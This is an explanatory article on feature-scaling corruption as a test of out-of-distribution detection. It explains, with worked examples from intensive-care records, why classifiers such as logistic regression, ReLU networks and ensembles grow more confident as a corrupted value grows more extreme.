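# Feature-scaling corruption as a test of out-of-distribution detection: why more abnormal values can make a model more confident

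## Features, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

Feature-scaling corruption is a test for machine-learning models that work from tables of measurements. A tester takes ordinary records, multiplies one measurement by 10, 100 or more to imitate a broken sensor, a software bug or a typing error, and checks whether the model becomes less certain. The test is used in research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) ran it on intensive-care data in *Trust Issues* and found that most of their models became more confident as the value became more abnormal.

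Suppose a patient's heart beats 80 times a minute, but a fault somewhere between the bedside monitor and the database adds a zero, so the record holds 800. That cannot be a real heart rate, so it is evidence of an equipment fault and provides hardly any information about the patient. In *Mouse Heart Rate in a Human*, Chhabra, Goel and colleagues (2012) described a man whose heart briefly reached about 600 beats a minute. The fastest rate they could find in the earlier medical literature was 480, and they put the theoretical limit for normal conduction near 300.

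Now the hospital feeds this record to a model that estimates the patient's risk of dying before discharge. Perhaps the model should output the same risk as before, since the patient's condition hasn't changed, or perhaps it should give no estimate and flag the monitor for checking. A standard classifier can't do the latter, because it divides all of its probability between two classes, survival and death, whatever the input.

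### From a heart rate to a probability

A feature, or covariate, is one input variable of a model. Ulmer and colleagues started from 14 clinical variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, body temperature and blood pH, recorded over the first 48 hours in intensive care. They cut each series into seven overlapping stretches (the whole period, the first 10%, the last 10% and so on) and computed six statistics on each stretch, such as the minimum, the mean and the number of measurements. This gave 588 features, 42 of them from heart rate, and one false reading could distort several. For simplicity, suppose heart rate enters the model as a single number.

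Engineers usually standardise a feature before a network sees it. They subtract the mean of the training data, μ, and divide by its standard deviation, σ:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If the training patients had a mean heart rate of 85 and a standard deviation of 15 (invented but plausible figures), a heart rate of 80 would become −0.33 after standardisation, close to the mean of 0, and the false 800 would become 47.7. Most training values would lie between −3 and 3. Standardisation only changes the units, so it doesn't cap the false value or flag it as abnormal.

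The network combines all the standardised features into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Writing $f_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on input $x$,

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

With two classes, as Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, show, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function of the difference between the logits:

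$$p(\text{death} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f_{\text{death}}(x) - f_{\text{survival}}(x))}}$$

Suppose the record with the correct heart rate produces a logit of 2 for survival and 0 for death. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 102 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

Confidence is the highest class probability, $\max_c p(c \mid x)$, here 0.88. With two classes it cannot fall below 0.5. A second common summary is entropy, which takes the whole distribution into account:

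$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Entropy is highest when the distribution is uniform and zero when one class has all the probability. Ulmer and Cinà's text reverses this, although their formula is right. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is log 2, about 0.69.

| Survival | Death | Confidence | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
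| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Confidence rises and entropy falls from the top of the table to the bottom. For a single two-class model, confidence and entropy always rank inputs in opposite order, so a tester learns nothing new by switching between them. With three or more classes, the two rankings may not be exact opposites.

A classifier's confidence can differ from the probability that its prediction is correct, although that is the intended meaning Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains to students in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. No digit is the correct answer for random noise, so 91% could not have been the probability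 of being correct.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

Training data come from a probability distribution over inputs, $p(x)$, and data from this distribution are called in-distribution. Ulmer and colleagues call a data point out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution, $q(x)$, and they call the change from $p(x)$ to $q(x)$ a covariate shift.

Other statisticians define covariate shift more narrowly, also requiring that the relation between features and outcome, $p(y \mid x)$, stay the same. Corrupted records can violate this requirement. If a milder fault doubles a heart rate of 80 to 160, the affected patients still have the mortality of patients with a heart rate of 80, which presumably differs from that of patients whose heart rate really is 160. The fault therefore changes the relation between a recorded 160 and the outcome, so feature-scaling corruption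 is a covariate shift only in the broad sense.

Most research on OOD detection studies a different kind of change. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) identifies the field's main target as semantic shift, in which inputs belong to classes absent from the training data. Its example is a food classifier that receives a selfie. Every label the classifier could give is wrong, so it should clearly reject the picture. The patient with the false 800 will either live or die, and both labels were in the training data. The rest of the record may still allow a good prediction, so the case for rejection is less clear, and a detector that does well on selfies may not do well here.

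Researchers also classify OOD data by how closely they resemble the training data. Near-OOD inputs are similar enough to pass for training data, while far-OOD inputs are plainly different. Valdenegro-Toro calls far-OOD samples "very easy to detect". A heart rate more than 47 standard deviations above the mean is far-OOD, and a one-line check on the permitted range would catch it. A classifier's confidence might not reveal it, because confidence does not measure distance from the training data.

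### Three questions that one number cannot answer

A model can be "uncertain" about a patient for at least three reasons. Malinin and Gales (2018) distinguish and name these three in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*.

Data uncertainty concerns which class is likely. If half of the patients with a given set of measurements die, a model is correct to output a probability of 0.5 for them. Data from more such patients would not change that probability.

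Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the parameters, the numbers a network learns during training. With few patients to learn from, many parameter settings fit the data about equally well but lead to different predictions, so more data reduces this uncertainty.

Distributional uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the input resembles the training data. The false 800 makes this uncertain even if the network's answer is right.

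Malinin and Gales wanted to separate these kinds of uncertainty because each calls for a different action. If an outcome is inherently random, a clinician can only plan for both results. Uncertain parameters are a reason to collect data from more patients, and an unfamiliar input is a reason to check the monitor. But as Malinin and Gales point out, high entropy can mean either that the classes overlap at this point or that the input lies far from the training data.

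Conversely, an unfamiliar input can produce low entropy. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat–dog classifier given a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane shares the features the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs, the classifier can label it a cat or a dog with high confidence. Li and colleagues also measured the opposite error, using ordinary pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that showed several labelled objects at once. Classifiers were uncertain about these pictures because more than one label was correct, so uncertainty only weakly separated them from pictures of classes missing from the training set.

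Researchers disagree about whether model uncertainty can stand in for distributional uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro recommends it as the premier method for OOD detection, arguing that it should be high in regions where the model had no data. Li and colleagues object that unlimited training data would remove uncertainty about the model's parameters, but OOD inputs would still exist. In their experiment with a simple classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made model uncertainty worse at detecting OOD inputs.

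The objection is strongest when the parameters can be determined from the data. But a flexible network may have many parameter settings that give the same predictions for every heart rate between 40 and 180 and different predictions at 800, and no amount of data from ordinary patients would distinguish between them. Uncertainty about the parameters could then remain where it is needed, in predictions for abnormal values. Whether a practical method captures that uncertainty has to be tested.

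The distinction between data uncertainty and model uncertainty still applies to newer model types such as prior-data fitted networks, which train on large numbers of simulated tables and can then make predictions for a real one. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025), the distribution these networks output mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

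### Scores, and how to grade them

A detection method boils an input down to one number, the OOD score, with higher values meaning that the input is more likely to be OOD. Software flags the input when its score reaches a chosen threshold. The methods fall into families according to where the number comes from:

- Output-based scores use a classifier's probabilities or logits. One minus the confidence is the simplest, and entropy is another.
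- Scores based on disagreement use several networks, or several variants of one network, and measure how far their predictions for the same input differ.
- Distance-based scores measure how far the input, or the network's internal representation of it, lies from the training data.
- Density-based scores ignore the classes and model the inputs alone. An input scores high if that model finds it improbable, or reconstructs it badly after compressing it.

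Classifications vary a little. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), for instance, treats reconstruction as a separate family. Roughly, output-based scores reflect which class is likely, disagreement reflects uncertainty about the parameters, and distance and density directly measure resemblance to the training data.

To evaluate an OOD score, testers need both clean and corrupted inputs and a measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake, for every possible threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the area as the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution input. Perfect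 detection gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Here is a small invented example with three patients, A, B and C, and a corrupted copy of each record.

| Record | Confidence | OOD score (1 − confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, clean | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| B, clean | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C, clean | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A, corrupted | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| B, corrupted | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| C, corrupted | 0.80 | 0.20 |

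Each of the three corrupted records can be paired with each of the three clean ones, which makes nine pairs. The corrupted record has the higher score in only one of them: C's corrupted copy, at 0.20, beats A's clean record, at 0.12. The AUROC is 1/9, or about 0.11. (A tie would count as half.)

This score is worse than one that carried no information, which would have come out near 0.5, because it tends to make corrupted inputs look safer than clean ones. If the ward had time to re-check two of the six records and picked those with the highest scores, it would re-check the clean records of B and C and miss all three corrupted ones. Picking two records at random would catch one corrupted record on average.

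A tester who already knows which records are corrupt can turn an AUROC of 0.11 into 0.89 by reversing the score. On a real ward, however, the reversed score would raise an alarm whenever the model was confident, so it would flag the patients with the clearest prognosis. It would also miss any fault that lowered confidence.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave noise images an average confidence of 91%, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits mostly got higher confidence. Detection can therefore work well even when strange inputs get high confidence, as long as ordinary inputs get higher confidence.

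Papers on medical models often report two AUROCs, which are easy to mix up. One measures performance on the main task and is the probability that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. Ulmer and colleagues' plain neural network reached about 0.85 on this measure on both of their hospital data sets. The other measures how well the OOD score detects unfamiliar inputs, and the same network can do very badly on it.

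## How feature-scaling corruption is done and what the first tests found

Researchers at Pacmed, a company in Amsterdam, published two studies in 2020 that used feature-scaling corruption on hospital records. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, tried it on four kinds of model. Ulmer and colleagues, a team that included Meijerink and Cinà, then tested more models with larger factors. The basic procedure was the same in both:

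1. Train the model on clean data and set aside a clean test set.
2. Pick one feature at random.
3. Copy the test set and multiply that feature by the scaling factor in every record of the copy.
4. Compute the OOD score of every record, clean and altered.
5. Compute the AUROC, counting the altered records as OOD and the clean ones as in-distribution.
6. Repeat with other features and average the AUROCs.
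7. Repeat everything with a different factor, without retraining the model.

With a factor of 1, the copy would be identical to the clean test set and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. A good detector's AUROC should rise towards 1 as the factor grows, because the altered value moves further from the values in the training data. If the model doesn't use the chosen feature, its scores don't change, and the AUROC stays at 0.5 however large the factor.

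The result depends heavily on whether features are multiplied before or after standardisation. With the earlier training mean of 85 and standard deviation of 15, a raw heart rate of 80 multiplied by 10 becomes 47.7 after standardisation. Multiplying the standardised value, −0.33, by 10 gives only −3.3, equivalent to a heart rate of 35, which is low but possible. Multiplying it by 100 gives −33, equivalent to a heart rate of −415. Multiplying after standardisation also raises values above the mean and lowers those below it. Both teams standardised their features, so they probably multiplied the standardised values, but neither description of the test specifies the order.

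### Faults that multiply a value

Meijerink and colleagues scaled features to imitate faulty sensors, software bugs and typing errors. Developers of testing software use the same operation. *JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021) presents a library of artificial data errors, one of which multiplies a random share of a column's values by 10, 100 or 1,000. It gives the example of a developer who accidentally changes code to record durations in milliseconds instead of seconds. *CURED* (2026), a web tool for deliberately damaging tables, gives multiplication by 10 as the effect of a wrong unit. Schelter and colleagues measure how much worse a model's predictions become, but not whether its uncertainty rises.

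Real records contain many unit mix-ups. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, warn that hospitals may store height in centimetres for some patients and metres for others, or change the unit for blood glucose over the years. At the University of Iowa, Knake, Ahuja and colleagues (2016), in *Quality of EHR data extractions for studies of preterm birth*, had to reconcile newborns' weights stored in ounces in one system and grams in another. The cleaning software used in *A framework for conducting GWAS using repeated measures data*, a study of children's body mass index, checks for weights in pounds entered as kilograms.

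The problem also occurs outside hospitals. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, study databases that software compiles from scientific papers. The hazards they list include lost decimal points and confusion between nanomolar and micromolar drug concentrations.

Typing errors often change a number by a power of ten. *A data quality assessment to inform hypertension surveillance* examined primary-care records in Alberta and found women's weights ranging from 1.8 to 477 kg. It suggests that some of the lowest came from typing 10 instead of 100. *Reducing number entry errors* describes one way this could happen. On many hospital devices, any key other than a digit or a decimal point ends the entry, so a nurse who meant to type 100 but pressed a wrong key after the second digit would enter 10.

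| Fault | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Weight in pounds stored as kilograms | 2.2 |
| Lost decimal point (36.6 becomes 366, 7.40 becomes 740) | 10 or 100 |
| Glucose in mg/dL stored as mmol/L | about 18 |
| Birth weight in grams stored as ounces | 28.35 |
| Height in centimetres stored as metres | 100 |
| Milliseconds stored as seconds, or nanomolar as micromolar | 1,000 |

Factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 are therefore realistic. None of these faults produces a factor of 10,000, the largest Ulmer and colleagues used, so a result at that factor is better read as a stress test.

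Each unit mix-up can also happen in reverse and make the value too small. If the quantity can't be negative, this error can only be so extreme. With the heart-rate figures above, even a false reading of 0 is only 5.7 standard deviations below the mean, while a reading that is too high can be any distance above it. Multiplying raw values by 10 or more never produces these milder, downward errors.

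Scaling imitates a faulty sensor less well. Albu and colleagues describe temperature probes that slip out of place and record something closer to room temperature, for example 32 °C, which is about 0.86 times the normal 37 °C. Doctors also deliberately cool some patients to such temperatures, so you can't identify the fault from the reading alone.

### How often such faults occur

Published error rates usually combine all kinds of mistakes, and large multiplications seem to be a small share. Phan, Borca and colleagues (2020), in *Automated data cleaning of paediatric anthropometric data from longitudinal electronic health records*, checked children's measurements at a hospital in Southampton, with an endocrinologist reviewing the data. About 0.2% of 89,258 weights and 3% of 55,688 heights were wrong, but 1,237 of the 1,730 faulty heights were simply at least a centimetre lower than an earlier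 measurement of the same child. *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data* identified 196 probable height or weight errors in a hospital's heart-failure records, or 0.13% of visits, and attributed some to staff swapping the two numbers.

Other studies report higher error rates, but these are weak evidence of how common scaling errors are. The body-mass-index study excluded between 4.2% and 16% of measurements in each group of children, but that includes duplicates and values copied forward from earlier visits. Knake and colleagues found errors in 8% of the birth weights they extracted, with a median discrepancy of 13 grams and a maximum of 548 grams. A forgotten conversion between grams and ounces would have caused an error of nearly two kilograms for a typical baby in their study, so it can't explain most of these errors. *Optimization of the Electronic Health Record for Research*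 reports that about 5% of weights were still wrong after an algorithm had removed the implausible ones. The remaining errors were presumably too small to make the weights look implausible.

A rare fault can affect many records at once if software causes it. In Southampton, under 1% of measurements over the whole period fell outside the World Health Organization's plausible limits, but the share rose above 2% in 2013, when the hospital was introducing a new electronic growth chart. The Pacmed test alters the chosen feature in every record, so it resembles a software change more than a nurse's occasional error.

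*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), which describes models at Meta, reports that engineering bugs almost always corrupt some features in systems that have tens of thousands of them. Many of these bugs do no harm, because a model's accuracy usually stays the same when an unimportant feature breaks.

Rare errors can still make up most of the extreme values. In Manoj and colleagues' data, errors made up 89% of the twenty largest values before cleaning. Some hospital software rejects body temperatures above 45 °C, according to Albu and colleagues, but other software accepts any number, so a false value can reach a model.

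### The first test: patients and bank customers

Meijerink and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. They selected 21,139 adult stays of at least 48 hours, about 13% of which ended in death. Their models used 714 features from the first 48 hours to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. To see whether the results held outside medicine, they also had models predict which of 10,000 bank customers would leave the bank, using 13 features.

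They compared four methods:

- The deep ensemble consisted of five neural networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. Its prediction was the average of the five probabilities.
- Monte Carlo (MC) dropout used a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen hidden units during training, and here it stayed on during prediction too. The researchers ran each record through the network 100 times and averaged the results.
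- Bootstrapped logistic regression averaged five much simpler models. Logistic regression adds up the features with fixed weights and converts the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function. Each of the five models learned from a different random resample of the training data.
- The variational autoencoder did not predict deaths or departures. It learned to convert a record into an internal code and then reconstruct the record from the code. Its OOD score was the reconstruction error.

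For the first three methods, the OOD score was the entropy of the averaged prediction.

The researchers rescaled 30 randomly selected features, one at a time, and averaged the results. The bank data have only 13 features, so 30 draws there would have repeated some of them. The methods text lists two scaling factors, 10 and 1,000, but the caption to the results mentions three. The third may be 100, but the paper's account of the experiment doesn't specify it.

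Only the variational autoencoder gave corrupted records higher uncertainty on average. The ensembles became more certain about them, so their scores were misleading as well as uninformative. Bootstrapped logistic regression had an extremely low AUROC on the bank data, which Meijerink and colleagues attributed to the model's lack of flexibility. But when they tried more flexible models and smaller training sets, they still found regions far from the training data where the models were confident.

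The failure appeared in two unrelated data sets, which is good evidence that it is not limited to hospital records. The evidence about ensembles in general is weaker, because the score was the entropy of the average prediction, which mixes the individual networks' uncertainty with the disagreement between them. A score that measured only disagreement might have done better.

### More models and larger factors

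Ulmer and colleagues tested such scores. They also added a second hospital data set, eICU, with 38,072 intensive-care stays from hospitals across the United States. Patients died in 12.5% of these stays. Models trained on either data set received the same 588 features.

For each of four factors, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, they altered 100 of these features in turn, never choosing the same feature twice for one factor, and averaged the 100 AUROCs. They did this for ten models. Besides the ordinary network, logistic regression, MC dropout and a deep ensemble, they included:

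- a network with recalibrated probabilities, meaning that the researchers adjusted its confidence after training so that it better matched how often predictions were right on clean data;
- a bootstrapped ensemble, whose networks each learned from a different sample of the training data;
- an anchored ensemble, which keeps each network's parameters close to its own randomly chosen set of values;
- Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a probability distribution for every parameter and makes predictions with several random draws from those distributions;
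- an autoencoder;
- probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), which describes the training data with a small number of directions of variation, 15 in this case, and estimates how probable a new record is.

Models that produce several predictions for one record allow three scores. The first is the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities of death, and the second is the entropy of their average. The third, mutual information, subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of the average prediction:

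$$I = H\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H[p_k]$$

Here $p_k$ is the $k$-th of $K$ predictions for the record. If all the predictions are the same, the two terms cancel and the mutual information is zero. If five networks give a patient a 99% risk of death and five others give a 1% risk, the average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while each prediction has an entropy of 0.06 nats. The mutual information is then about 0.64 nats. Mutual information and standard deviation can therefore be high only when the predictions disagree.

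| Models | OOD scores | Result as the factor grew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, recalibrated network, logistic regression | Confidence, entropy | AUROC fell, to well below chance |
| Deep ensemble, bootstrapped ensemble, MC dropout | Standard deviation, entropy, mutual information | AUROC fell, to well below chance |
| Anchored ensemble, Bayes-by-Backprop | Standard deviation, entropy, mutual information | Exceptions to the fall |
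| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Exception to the fall |
| Probabilistic PCA | Log-probability of the record | Exception to the fall |

The pattern was similar on both hospital data sets and changed little with the choice of score. The low AUROCs for standard deviation and mutual information mean that the members of an ordinary ensemble tended to agree more about corrupted records than about clean ones, so measuring disagreement separately did not fix the method.

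Some of the other failures overlap, so they add less evidence than separate failures would. For a single two-class model, confidence and entropy count as one result. Recalibration applies one formula, fitted on clean data, to all of a network's outputs. This largely preserves their order, so the AUROC changes little.

The average over 100 features is stronger evidence. Any feature that a network ignored would have contributed an AUROC of 0.5 and pulled the average towards chance. The average could fall far below 0.5 only if many features produced even lower AUROCs. But an average can hide features on which detection worked, so a hospital worried about one monitor would need the results for that monitor's features.

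### Which exceptions count

Bayes-by-Backprop's success at detection is doubtful because the model was poor at predicting death, the task it was trained for. Its AUROC was only 0.63 on MIMIC-III and 0.61 on eICU, against about 0.85 for the ordinary network. A model this inaccurate would be of little use to a hospital, even if it detected faulty monitors. Ulmer and colleagues had trouble training it properly even after an extensive search for good settings, and they suspect that its apparent skill at detection came from a poor fit to the data.

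The anchored ensemble is a more serious candidate because it resisted the fall while predicting death almost as well as the ordinary network (AUROC 0.83 versus 0.84). Ulmer and colleagues conjecture that anchoring keeps the networks different enough to disagree about abnormal values. But the advantage was inconsistent across their other experiments.

The autoencoder and probabilistic PCA succeeded because their scores measure how unusual a record is, not which outcome is likely. The variational autoencoder in the earlier study, a model of the same kind, also succeeded. These models were much less reliable at recognising unfamiliar groups of patients, so their success with absurd values does not extend to OOD data in general.

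All of these results come from an artificial version of the fault. If a software update multiplied every heart-rate measurement by 10, four of the six statistics in these studies would grow tenfold, namely the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. The number of measurements would not change, and neither would the skew, which measures how lopsided the values are and doesn't depend on their unit. Because each statistic is calculated for seven stretches of time, the update would multiply 28 features at once. The test multiplies only one, so it could produce a patient whose highest heart rate in the first few hours is absurd while the mean for the same hours is normal.

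A third of the 588 features are counts or skews, which no unit error could scale. A more realistic test could be easier or harder for a classifier. Detecting 28 extreme values with a reconstruction-based score should be at least as easy as detecting one, but the 28 changes could reinforce or offset each other in a classifier's logits.

### Why an earlier study favoured ensembles

Meijerink and colleagues said their findings conflicted with a large comparison published the year before, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). In it, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested methods on images, text and one table of advertising data, and concluded that deep ensembles performed best on most measures when the data changed.

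Their table came from the advertising company Criteo and contained 37 million records of whether someone clicked on an advertisement. Each record had 13 numerical features and 26 categorical ones, which hold labels. The researchers corrupted only the categorical features. They gave each label a set probability of being replaced with a random one, and raised that probability step by step to make the corruption more severe. This imitates online data in which labels appear and disappear over time.

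Ensembles of ten networks ranked clicks above non-clicks best at most levels of corruption, and their lead generally grew as the corruption increased. They also usually had the best Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A prediction of 0.9 for an event that occurs scores 0.01. When the researchers randomised more than 60% of the labels, MC dropout had a better Brier score than the ensembles.

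These measures assess predictions on corrupted data, but they don't test whether uncertainty separates corrupted records from clean ones. An ensemble can predict clicks better than other methods on corrupted records and still fail to flag the corruption. Ulmer and colleagues stress that this kind of robustness does not imply an ability to detect the change. Ovadia and colleagues did examine uncertainty on wholly unfamiliar images, with mixed results. Their ensembles trained on pictures of animals and vehicles had high entropy on photographs of house numbers, but most methods were confidently wrong when classifiers trained on handwritten digits were given images from a different data set.

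The two kinds of corruption also affect a network differently. The Criteo model sorted every label, familiar or not, into one of a fixed number of groups, each with its own set of input numbers. A random label therefore gave the network numbers it already had for some group. The combination of labels in a record might be strange, but no single input became enormous. Multiplying a heart rate by 1,000, by contrast, gives the network a number far outside its training range. The closest equivalent in the Criteo data would have been to multiply the 13 numerical features, which Ovadia and colleagues left unchanged.

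## Why a classifier's confidence rises with the size of a value

Logistic regression is the simplest of the models that failed the test, and a single feature is enough to show why. Suppose a model estimates the risk of death from the standardised heart rate $z$ alone, with invented weights:

$$\text{logit} = -2 + 0.5z$$

A patient one standard deviation above the mean ($z = 1$) has a logit of −1.5 and a probability of death of 0.18, so the model predicts survival with a confidence of 0.82. We then multiply $z$ by larger and larger factors.

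| Factor | Logit | Probability of death | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Uncertainty rises to a peak at factor 4, where the value crosses the boundary between the two predictions. At factor 7, the model is exactly as confident as it was about the clean record, but in the opposite outcome. At any larger factor, it is more confident about the corrupted record than about the clean one. At factor 100, its confidence is about $10^{-21}$ below 1.

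For a patient one standard deviation below the mean, the classifier's confidence starts at 0.92 on the clean record and rises without first passing through an uncertain stage, because every factor above 1 moves the value further from the boundary.

This matters for the AUROC, which pools all patients. If the clean values of $z$ follow a normal distribution, and the tester multiplies them all by $\alpha$, the AUROC of this model's uncertainty is

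$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{8}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + 1}}\right) - \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 0.47 at factor 4, 0.29 at 10, 0.03 at 100 and 0.003 at 1,000. So even at factor 4, which makes one patient's prediction as uncertain as it can be, the test as a whole does slightly worse than chance. The hospital models had 588 features instead of one, but their AUROCs fell in the same way.

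Confidence rises because the model extrapolates. Each extra standard deviation of heart rate adds 0.5 to the logit, both within the training data's range of about −3 to 3 and at any distance beyond it. For the patient whose heart rate of 80 became 800, the model predicts survival with a confidence of 0.90 from the correct $z$ of −0.33. The false $z$ of 47.7 gives a logit of nearly 22 and a predicted risk of death of 0.9999999997.

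### A network made of straight pieces

A ReLU network can fit nonlinear patterns that logistic regression can't. But far enough outside the training data, it is also a linear formula, so its scores generally don't level off there.

Each hidden unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one hidden layer. For a given input $x$, let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then the logits are

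$$f(x) = W_2 D (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = Vx + a$$

with $V = W_2 D W_1$ and $a = W_2 D b_1 + b_2$. The matrix $V$ has a row for each class and a column for each feature. Its entry $v_{cd}$ is the amount by which the logit of class $c$ changes when feature $d$ rises by 1. More layers lead to longer products but the same form.

$V$ and $a$ change only when some unit switches on or off. All inputs with the same on/off pattern form a linear region, on which the network computes one formula. With $n$ hidden units there are at most $2^n$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) point out in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that convolutional layers, residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling preserve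 this structure, so many image classifiers have it too.

Multiplying features by a growing factor moves the record along a straight line through these regions. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the record can't leave a region and come back later. Since there are finitely many regions, the record must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, every logit is a straight-line function of the factor.

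Hein and colleagues prove this for an input whose features all grow together, and Ulmer and Cinà prove it for a single growing feature. The argument only requires that the record move in a straight line, so it applies whether a tester multiplies values before or after standardisation, although the record can end in different regions in the two cases, and the model can favour different classes.

### When every feature grows

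Hein and colleagues' main theorem concerns an input $x$ with all its features multiplied by $\alpha$. Assume that in no linear region does $V$ have two identical rows. Then for almost any $x$ there is a class $k$ whose probability approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p(k \mid \alpha x) = 1$$

The proof compares logits in the final region. Writing $v_k$ for the row of $V$ that belongs to class $k$, the lead of class $k$ over another class $l$ is

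$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$

The constants $a_k$ and $a_l$ don't grow, so for large $\alpha$ the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ leads all the others by a margin that keeps increasing. Softmax is exponential in these margins, so the other probabilities shrink towards zero. The words "almost any" exclude inputs for which two classes tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$. A randomly drawn input has zero probability of being one of these.

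The theorem doesn't specify how large $\alpha$ must be, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They multiplied images of random noise until an ordinary classifier was 99.9% confident about them. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two classifiers of everyday objects and animals. These factors are no larger than those in the hospital tests, so in practice confidence can get close to its limit without more scaling than those tests use.

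### When one feature grows

If only one feature grows, as in the hospital tests, the lead of class $k$ over class $l$ in the final region becomes

$$\alpha\,(v_{kd} - v_{ld})\,x_d + r$$

where $d$ is the corrupted feature and $r$ collects everything that doesn't change with $\alpha$, including the contributions of all the other features. However much evidence those features hold, it is a fixed amount, and a large enough $\alpha$ outweighs it.

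Ulmer and Cinà draw two conclusions from this. Their Proposition 2, the counterpart of Hein and colleagues' theorem, is that the probability of some class approaches 1 if the final region's $V$ has no zero entries and its column $d$ has no repeated entries. Their Proposition 1 is that the predictions stop responding to the input. If $V$ has no zero entries, the gradient of every class probability (its rate of change with respect to all the features) shrinks to zero. Ulmer and Cinà also extend this to groups of networks.

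A small invented network shows the whole process. Its inputs are standardised heart rate $z_1$ and standardised body temperature $z_2$, and it has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; z_1 + z_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 2 - z_1)$$

$$f_{\text{survival}} = h_1 + 2h_2, \qquad f_{\text{death}} = 2h_1 - 1$$

Take a patient with $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0.5$, and multiply only the heart rate.

| Factor | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Survival logit | Death logit | Confidence |
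| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 20 | 0.99993 |
| 100 | 100.5 | 0 | 100.5 | 200 | 1.00 |

At the start both units are on. The second one switches off when the heart rate reaches 2, and no further switch occurs. The two regions have the matrices

$$V_{\text{start}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V_{\text{final}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

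with survival in the top row and heart rate in the left column. In the final region both logits rise, but death gains 2 per standard deviation and survival only 1, so the lead of death is $z_1 + z_2 - 1$. At factor 100, a body temperature would have to be 99 standard deviations below the mean to make the prediction uncertain again.

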